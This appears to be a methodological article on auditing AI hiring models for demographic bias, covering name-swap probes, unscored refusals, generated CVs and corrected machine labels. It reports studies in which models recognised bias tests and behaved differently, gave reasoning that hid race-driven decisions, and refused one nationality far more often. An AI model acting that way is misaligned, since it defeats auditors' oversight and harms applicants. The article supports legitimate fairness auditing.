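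Some combinations of details are also implausible. If a tester changes an applicant's gender but leaves in a reference to a women's college, the contradiction may affect the model's output. Gaebler and colleagues replaced applicants' colleges with large, diverse universities of similar standing and removed references to husbands, wives and parenthood. This made the versions consistent but removed details that might trigger bias in real applications.

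### Disparities that a swap leaves in place

Changing a name leaves the rest of the application unchanged, and Gaebler and colleagues found evidence that disparities can come from the rest of the application. When they removed names, pronouns and other obvious signals from the real applications, the differences in selection rates hardly changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text.

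Testers can also change details associated with race, such as a college. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed names from CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network. Some models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges over those linked to mostly White colleges of similar standing. A college also signals prestige and academic focus, so this result is harder to interpret than one from changing a name.

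A probe also can't show whether the model is equally accurate for both groups. Suppose the model underrates a foreign degree that many good candidates in group B have. It may underrate the degree equally under every name, in which case changing the name wouldn't reveal the problem. To discover it, the employer would need to know which candidates could do the job well.

The probe can still help explain the employer's 15-point gap. If changing the names on group B's CVs raises their invitation rate by five points, the other ten points must come from something else in the applications. With only 30 such CVs the split would be rough, but the employer could use it to decide whether to look first at how names affect the model's decisions or at how the model weighs experience.

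### Instructions can create or reverse a bias

Karvonen and Marks found that a model can pass a simple test and fail a realistic one. They gave models real CVs under different names, along with instructions not to discriminate. In the simple version, the racial gap in interview rates was close to zero. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All four models favoured Black candidates.

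Asking those three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The models' explanations did not reveal the gaps. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the race or gender signal changed, but never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning.

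The wording of the job advertisement can also affect a model's bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language led some models to favour non-White candidates, while language about "cultural fit" led some to penalise them. Two employers using the same model could therefore get opposite biases if they word their advertisements differently.

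Some changes of wording have little effect on the results. Gaebler and colleagues reworded their instructions several times, and the results varied only modestly. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* found no effect from two rewordings, but it found that models favoured whichever candidate came first in a list. This advantage was about as large as any demographic effect it measured. The employer can't predict which details will matter for its own system, so it should test with its real advertisement, instructions and format.

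### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave better if it can tell it is being tested for bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* gave models four copies of the same application under names from different racial groups and asked for a ranking. The models ranked all four equally every time. When they were later asked in an open question what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of their answers.

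The models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a racial preference. Equal applications should get equal ranks, but a test with such an obvious answer reveals little about how a model ranks real applicants, who all differ.

The researchers therefore mixed applications of different quality, so that no single request looked like an audit. After this change, only 2% of the models' answers to the open question mentioned a fairness test. The figure was 70% when the question was multiple-choice, but it was 74% for similar requests with no racial comparison, so the options themselves seem to have suggested the answer. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) compares this kind of problem to "demand characteristics" in psychology, where participants pick up on what an experimenter is looking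 for.

An employer can reduce the risk by formatting each version exactly like a real application and submitting it in a separate conversation, so that the model never processes the two together. The model might still recognise an invented CV, which is another reason to start from real ones.

### Refusals that nobody scores

Many bias audits discard refusals, such as "I can't assist with that request", before scoring the rest. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) show that this can remove the disparity from the results. They asked three small models about American and North Korean people with various mental health conditions. Some questions were about attitudes, such as how the model would feel about renting the person a room, and others were about what action to take. Gemma 3 and Mistral never refused, but Llama 3.1 often did.

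| Questions to Llama 3.1 | Refused, North Korean | Refused, American | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 |
| Actions | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 |

The researchers then ran seven scoring tools on the refusals, including lists of offensive words and language models acting as judges. None detected the disparity. Most of the tools that could distinguish between answers scored a polite refusal as unbiased, so including the refusals made the treatment of North Koreans look better. One word list showed a larger gap, but only because it contained "can", which its software matched inside "can't".

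A better judge would not solve the problem if it still read one answer at a time. The Llama judge sometimes identified a refusal as unequal service, but a single answer could not show which group the model refused more often. An auditor has to count refusals by group and report them separately from the content of the answers.

Mistakes in counting refusals can also change the result. The researchers' original search missed twenty of Llama's refusals because they used a curly apostrophe in "can't". Without a correction, the ratio for questions about actions would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

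This evidence comes from one small model, and sanctions on North Korea may explain some of its refusals. But the same thing could happen in a hiring probe. Gao and colleagues, for instance, excluded any answer that contained neither "yes" nor "no". Suppose our employer's model refuses to assess ten of the 200 CVs under group B names and none under group A names. If the employer drops those ten pairs, the other 190 may show no gap. But if its software treats a refusal as a rejection, the names could be lowering group B's acceptance rate by up to five percentage points. Ten refusals against none would also be strong evidence on their own, with a p-value of 0.2%.

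### Building a probe from the employer's own cases

The employer should start with last year's 200 CVs and the job advertisement, instructions, cut-off and model settings it uses in practice. Before running anything, it should write down which groups it will compare, which outcome counts as favourable and how it will treat refusals.

The employer then removes the real names and contact details and makes two versions of every CV, drawing each name at random from a list of at least 20 names per group. Both versions need an invented name, because an employer that compared an edited CV with the original could mistake a reaction to the editing for a reaction to the group. The employer should also ask the model, in separate conversations, which group each name suggests.

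Some extra runs show how much the answers vary for other reasons.

| Version of each CV | Runs | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Group A name | 200 | Main comparison |
| Group B name | 200 | Main comparison |
| Both versions again, unchanged | 400 | How often the model contradicts itself |
| A different group A name | 200 | How much a harmless change matters |

The employer should run these 1,000 prompts in random order, so that a change on the provider's servers doesn't affect one group more than the other. If the model ranks applicants in batches, the employer should change one person at a time within a real batch and shuffle the order. The main analysis applies McNemar's test to one pair of answers per CV. The repeated runs measure instability and don't count as extra cases.

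With 200 pairs, the employer has about a 77% chance of detecting a five-point gap if 6% of CVs flip against group B and 1% flip in its favour. If it finds a gap, it can read the CVs that flipped and look for a pattern, such as a particular kind of job or an instruction that leaves room for discretion. It can then change the instructions and rerun the same CVs, along with some new ones to check that any improvement isn't specific to the old set.

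If the decision changes for seven CVs in each direction, the 95% interval for the effect of the names extends about 3.7 points either side of zero. The employer could then rule out a five-point effect with the same equivalence test that would need 32 years of ordinary records. A model whose decisions were this unstable but unaffected by names would pass about 70% of the time.

An employer without the technical staff to do this could ask its provider to run the probe with the employer's own instructions and CVs. Once the prompts are written, either can rerun the probe on the day the model changes.

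## Can generated cases or machine-made labels fill the gap?

A counterfactual probe can't supply more applicants from group B or reveal which rejected applicants would have done the job well. A generator could produce the missing cases, and a machine labeller could estimate the correct outcome for real cases where it is unknown. Machine labels can make an audit more precise if people check a random sample of them in each group. Generated cases can expose faults in a model, but they add no facts about group B's real applicants.

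### How a generator makes cases for a small group

A generator is a model that learns the patterns in real records and produces new records with similar patterns. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) was an early proposal to use one for audits. The auditor trains the generator on all the real test cases, uses it to produce many cases from the small group, and runs the audited model on them. The generator only has to produce applications if the auditor is measuring favourable rates, but measuring error rates also requires it to produce the correct outcome for each application.

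Generating cases can work because groups have a lot in common. A generator might learn from 170 group A applicants how job titles relate to years of experience, and then need only a few group B applicants to learn how group B differs. If the groups share those patterns, its estimates for group B will be less noisy than the raw results.

The method did well on five medical and financial datasets. In one set-up, about 2,100 records trained the generator and another 19,600 provided the reference answers. For groups defined by two attributes, the average error in estimated accuracy was about 12 percentage points with generated cases and 20 with the real test cases alone. This comparison excluded groups with fewer than 100 records. When van Breugel and colleagues cut groups to fewer than ten records, the estimates were still good, but their intervals were 10 to 20 points wide. The researchers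 advise collecting more data in such cases.

The error also depended heavily on the generator. For one group that made up 1% of the records, the average error was about 1 point with the best of three generators and 26 and 38 points with the others. The best generator also came out ahead on a general measure of how closely the generated data resembled real data. But a generator can match a dataset well overall and still misrepresent one group in it. Even the best one was wrong by 18 points for a group that made up 9% of the records, which is more than our employer's whole disparity.

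### Ten thousand CVs from 30 people

Suppose that one year the model invites 17 of group B's 30 applicants, or 57%. If the true rate is 45%, a result at least this high will occur by chance in about one year in seven. The employer trains a generator on the 30 CVs and has it write 10,000 more. Even if the generator reproduces the 30 applicants' characteristics perfectly, the model will invite about 57% of the generated applicants too.

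| Evidence | Invited | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 real CVs | 57% | 39% to 74% |
| 10,000 generated CVs | 57% | 56% to 58% |

The true rate, 45%, is inside the wide interval and far outside the narrow one. The narrow interval is calculated as if the generated CVs came from 10,000 independent people, but all the generator's information about group B comes from 30 people. Over many years, only about 2% of intervals calculated this way would include the true rate.

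A generator that also learns from group A fills the gaps in group B's data with group A's patterns. This amounts to partial pooling, except that the weight on group B's own data depends on the generator's design and training, and nobody reports that weight. If the generator makes group B's CVs too much like group A's, the model may invite 57% of them because of that similarity, again with an interval only two points wide. Real records from other employers, unlike generated CVs, would contain new facts about group B.

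Van Breugel's team measures uncertainty by training several generators from different random starting points and comparing their results. In their experiments, intervals built this way contained the right answer more often than intervals from resampling the real data. The spread between generators shows how much the training process affects the results, but all the generators are trained on the same 30 people, so their results can be similar even if those people were unusual. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) also recommends using several generators, because an analyst who trains and tests a model on one generator's output gets a biased estimate of the model's accuracy.

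### Evaluations that reuse the same patients

More recent studies report better results, but some gave the generator information that a real auditor would lack. In *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025) generated intensive-care patients for 32 groups formed by age, sex and ethnicity, to estimate how well a model ranked patients by risk within each group. They used 80% of a group's real patients as the reference, then checked whether the generated patients or a small test set of the other 20% gave a result closer to it. The generated patients came closer in 72% to 84% of the groups.

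However, the generator had trained on all of those patients, including the reference set. The small test set contained a fifth of each group, while the generator had learned from the whole group. An auditor with access to that many real patients could test the model on them directly. The experiment shows that a good generator can preserve information about a group, which is useful when a hospital can't share its records. It doesn't show that a generator can make up for patients the hospital never saw.

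The team's later study of chest scans, *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026), has a similar weakness. It tested models that detect COVID-19, but at least 457 of the 746 patients in its reference set also had scans in the generator's training data. The team scored the models on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

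| Real scan images in the small test set | Average error, real images | Average error, generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,500 in the group | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| 1,500 or more in the group | 0.070 | 0.178 |

Generated images were better for small groups and worse for large ones, where the generator's flaws mattered more than sampling noise. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that the 1,500-image threshold applies only to their generator. Those 1,500 images represent only about 17 people, because each patient contributed about 90 images on average. When a separate model guessed age from the generated images, it matched the requested age group only 33% to 37% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing among five groups. The guessing model may have caused some of the mismatches, but they leave doubt about whether a generated image of a patient over 80 resembles one of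 a real patient that age.

*A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) found that performance gaps between groups on generated X-rays closely matched those on real ones. The researchers generated the X-rays from real radiology reports and the patients' demographic details, so this test also depended on having plenty of real cases.

### CVs written by language models

An employer can ask a language model to write CVs instead of training a generator on its own applicants. The CVs will reflect what the language model has learned about people like those in group B, including stereotypes. If the language model gives women more career breaks than real female applicants have, the audit will measure how the hiring model treats that stereotype.

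Generated CVs can look real and still be unrepresentative. In *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (2025), 300 online workers correctly distinguished real CVs from generated ones 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The generated CVs also matched reference figures on characteristics such as age. But a hiring model responds to combinations of details, and a set of CVs can have a realistic mix of ages and a realistic mix of job titles while pairing them in unrealistic ways.

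If the same family of language models writes the CVs and scores them, the scores may also reflect that family's tendency to favor its own style. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) therefore recommends using different families for the two tasks.

*PopResume* (2026) builds CVs by fixed rules from US population statistics, so that an auditor can separate legally permissible causes of a disparity from impermissible ones. *PopResume* acknowledges that nobody can check whether the method recovers a hiring model's true bias, because that bias can't be observed directly in realistic hiring. One employer's applicants may also differ from the general population.

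Generated CVs are better suited to testing the audit itself. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) describes a set of 10,000 invented candidates in which the researchers planted disparities, such as giving women two fewer skills on average and a 15% higher probability of a gap in their CV. A good audit tool should flag the attributes with planted disparities and no others. Our employer could test its own planned analysis in the same way.

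Generated cases can also show that a fault exists. If the model misreads a foreign degree in an invented CV, it will probably misread the same degree in a real one. The employer can fix the fault without knowing how many applicants have that degree, but it needs real applications to learn how much of its 15-point gap the fault causes.

### What machine labels can and cannot add

Machine labels address the shortage of known outcomes. Experts need time to judge whether a refused applicant was qualified, just as they do to label medical records. Labelling one hospital discharge summary can take up to ten minutes.

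Machine-made labels can't increase the number of applicants. In this year's records, the model refused 17 people from group B. If 30% of such people are qualified, an estimate based on 17 perfect labels would still have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The employer might as well have people read all 17 files. Machine labels become useful when there are hundreds of cases and too little time to read them, as with a provider or a pool of employers.

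### Estimating errors from the model's own scores

Many models give each case a score, such as a 90% probability that an applicant is qualified. If the scores are calibrated, 90% of the applicants who score 90% are qualified. An auditor could then estimate the model's accuracy without labels by averaging the probabilities that its decisions were right.

Real scores are rarely so reliable, and they may be wrong in different ways for different groups. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) uses a few labelled cases to fit a correction curve for each group, which turns the model's scores into better probabilities. The curves share a prior, so the curve for a group with few labels also draws on data from the other groups. The method applies many plausible versions of the curves to the unlabelled cases to get a range for the gap between groups.

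For one type of model, the average error in the estimated accuracy gap between racial groups fell from 16.5 points to 3.9 with only ten labelled census records. Most of that improvement can't have come from the ten labels. The prior is centred on the assumption that the scores are already calibrated, so with few labels the estimate relies heavily on the audited model's own confidence. If that model made errors about group B with high confidence, the estimate would make it look fairer than it is.

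Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a curve of the wrong shape causes persistent bias, and that their intervals became overconfident as the number of labels grew. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, measured the problem in a simulation where the scores behaved differently across groups. With 400 labels, the method's 95% intervals contained the true gap in true positive rates only about 70% of the time. With 1,000 labels, they contained it less than 40% of the time, because they had narrowed around the wrong value.

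### Correcting machine labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference avoids relying on the shape of a curve. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use human labels to measure how far the machine labels are off on average, and then subtract that error. Write 1 for "qualified" and 0 for "not qualified". If people check n files at random and the machine alone labels the other N, the estimated share of qualified people is:

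estimate = machine average on the N files − average of (machine label − human label) on the n files

variance = variance of (machine label − human label)/n + variance of machine labels/N

The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. If people and the machine nearly always agree, the first term is close to zero, and the result is almost as precise as if people had read every file. If they often disagree, the correction is noisy.

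Suppose the 50 employers pool a year's records, in which the model refused 825 people from group B. Recruiters read 100 of these files, chosen at random, and judge 30 people qualified. The human labels alone give an estimate that 30% of the refused people were qualified, with a margin of error of 9.0 points.

A good labeller wrongly accepts five of the 100 people and wrongly rejects three, so the share it marks as qualified is two points too high. It marks 32% of the other 725 as qualified, so the corrected estimate is 32 − 2, or 30%. The variance is 0.0796/100 + 0.2176/725, or about 0.0011, which gives a margin of 6.5 points, the same as about 190 human labels would give.

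A poor labeller wrongly accepts 16 people and wrongly rejects 14. Its average error is also two points, so the estimate is still 30%. But the variance of the disagreements is now almost 0.30, and the margin grows to 11.3 points, which is wider than if the employers had ignored the machine's labels.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the machine labels a weight between zero and one, chosen to suit their accuracy.

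| Disagreements per 100 files | Human labels only | Full weight on machine labels | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | ±9.0 points | ±6.5 points | ±5.8 points |
| 30 | ±9.0 points | ±11.3 points | ±8.6 points |

With the best weight, the poor labeller does no harm, but it saves the recruiters very little work.

### When the labeller errs more on one group

The labeller may itself be biased. Suppose that 30% of the people the model refused in group A were qualified, compared with 40% in group B, so its refusals are wrong more often in group B. The labeller mistakenly labels 5% of unqualified people in both groups as qualified. It misses 10% of the qualified people in group A but 40% of those in group B, perhaps because it doesn't recognise their degrees.

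| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people among those refused | 30% | 40% |
| Machine labels | 30.5% | 27% |
| After one correction for everybody | 32.6% | 29.1% |
| After a separate correction for each group | 30% | 40% |

The machine labels reverse the disparity. A single correction moves both groups by the same amount, so the error in the gap stays the same. Only a separate correction for each group recovers the true rates. The same labeller could also create a disparity where none exists. If 30% of the refused people in each group were qualified, its labels would give rates of 30.5% for group A and 21.5% for group B.

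Separate corrections require enough human labels from each group. A random sample of 200 refused files would contain only about 39 from group B, so the recruiters should draw 100 from each group. The machine labels would then cut the margin for group A from 9.0 to 5.2 points, but for group B only from 9.6 to 8.8. The labeller helps least with the group whose files it labels least accurately, which is probably the group that prompted the audit.

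Gao and Gronsbell also correct within each group. Their method predicts the missing outcomes using flexible curves and facts about each person, such as age and insurance. They tested it on a model that detects depression from discharge summaries, with 872 labelled patients and 28,766 unlabelled ones. Compared with using human labels alone, it cut the variance of the estimated gaps in error rates between White and non-White patients by at least 43.5%, which narrows the interval by about a quarter. In a simulation where the smallest group had about 40 labels, the intervals from every method tested, including the ordinary one, became less reliable.

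Errors can also cancel out within a group, for instance if the labeller is too generous to weak candidates and too harsh on strong ones. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) therefore measures a language model's bias towards a group separately at each level of confidence. Correcting the average is enough to estimate the overall share of qualified people, but an employer that wants to know what would happen at a different cut-off needs these separate measurements.

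### When a machine labels the group

An employer without demographic records might use a machine to guess which applicants belong to group B. These labels can distort the measured gap even if most of them are right. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) demonstrates this by comparing pay in remote and on-site jobs. A language model labeled 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or on-site. It rarely marked an on-site job as remote, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than similar remote jobs it found. With the model's labels, the estimated pay advantage of remote jobs was about 9% instead of 15%.

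More data would not have helped. In 200 resampled datasets as large as the original, the ordinary 95% interval never contained the correct figure. The usual check, reading a sample of the advertisements marked as remote, would have missed the errors, which were among those not marked as remote. Farahat recommends having readers who can't see the outcome check samples from both groups of advertisements. In hiring, readers would check people the machine placed in group A and people it placed in group B, without seeing whom the model invited.

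More accurate labels can produce less accurate estimates of the gap between groups. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) recalibrated a standard method of inferring race from surnames and neighbourhoods, and added language models' answers. The answers improved the predictions of people's race, but the resulting estimates of differences between groups were more biased than the original method's, partly because of the recalibration.

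### Checks against real cases

To validate generated cases, an auditor needs real cases the generator has never seen. With 30 group B applicants, the employer could train the generator on 15 and compare its output with the other 15. But the invitation rate for 15 real applicants has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, so the comparison could reveal only a large error in the generated cases.

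A provider can run a better test by treating a large group as if it were small. It might take a group with 1,500 real applicants, give the generator only 30 of them, and compare the results with the other 1,470. Repeating this with different sets of 30 would show how often the method's intervals contain the right answer. If they contain it much less than 95% of the time, they are too narrow to use for group B. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because group B may differ from the rest in ways that the larger group does not. Any report should give the number of generated cases alongside the number of real people they were based on.

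The main requirement for machine labels is that people check a random sample from each group in the population the claim is about. The employer can't use the people it hired as that sample, even with reweighting, because applicants the model rejected had no chance of being included. It needs to have experts assess some of the rejected applicants' files, or interview a few of those applicants.

The checked files must also be separate from the files used to develop the labeller. If the employer rewrites its labelling instructions until the labels match the recruiters' on the 100 files, the measured error will be lower than the labeller's error on other files. The employer should adjust the instructions on one set of files and calculate the correction on another, then check a new sample whenever the labeller or the mix of applicants changes.

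Finally, the correction makes machine labels agree with human ones, including any prejudice in them. If recruiters also undervalue group B's foreign degrees, the corrected estimate will be precise but still miss the disparity. Two recruiters should judge each file against criteria written in advance, without seeing names or the model's decision. Where possible, the employer should also compare their judgements with how the people it hired performed.
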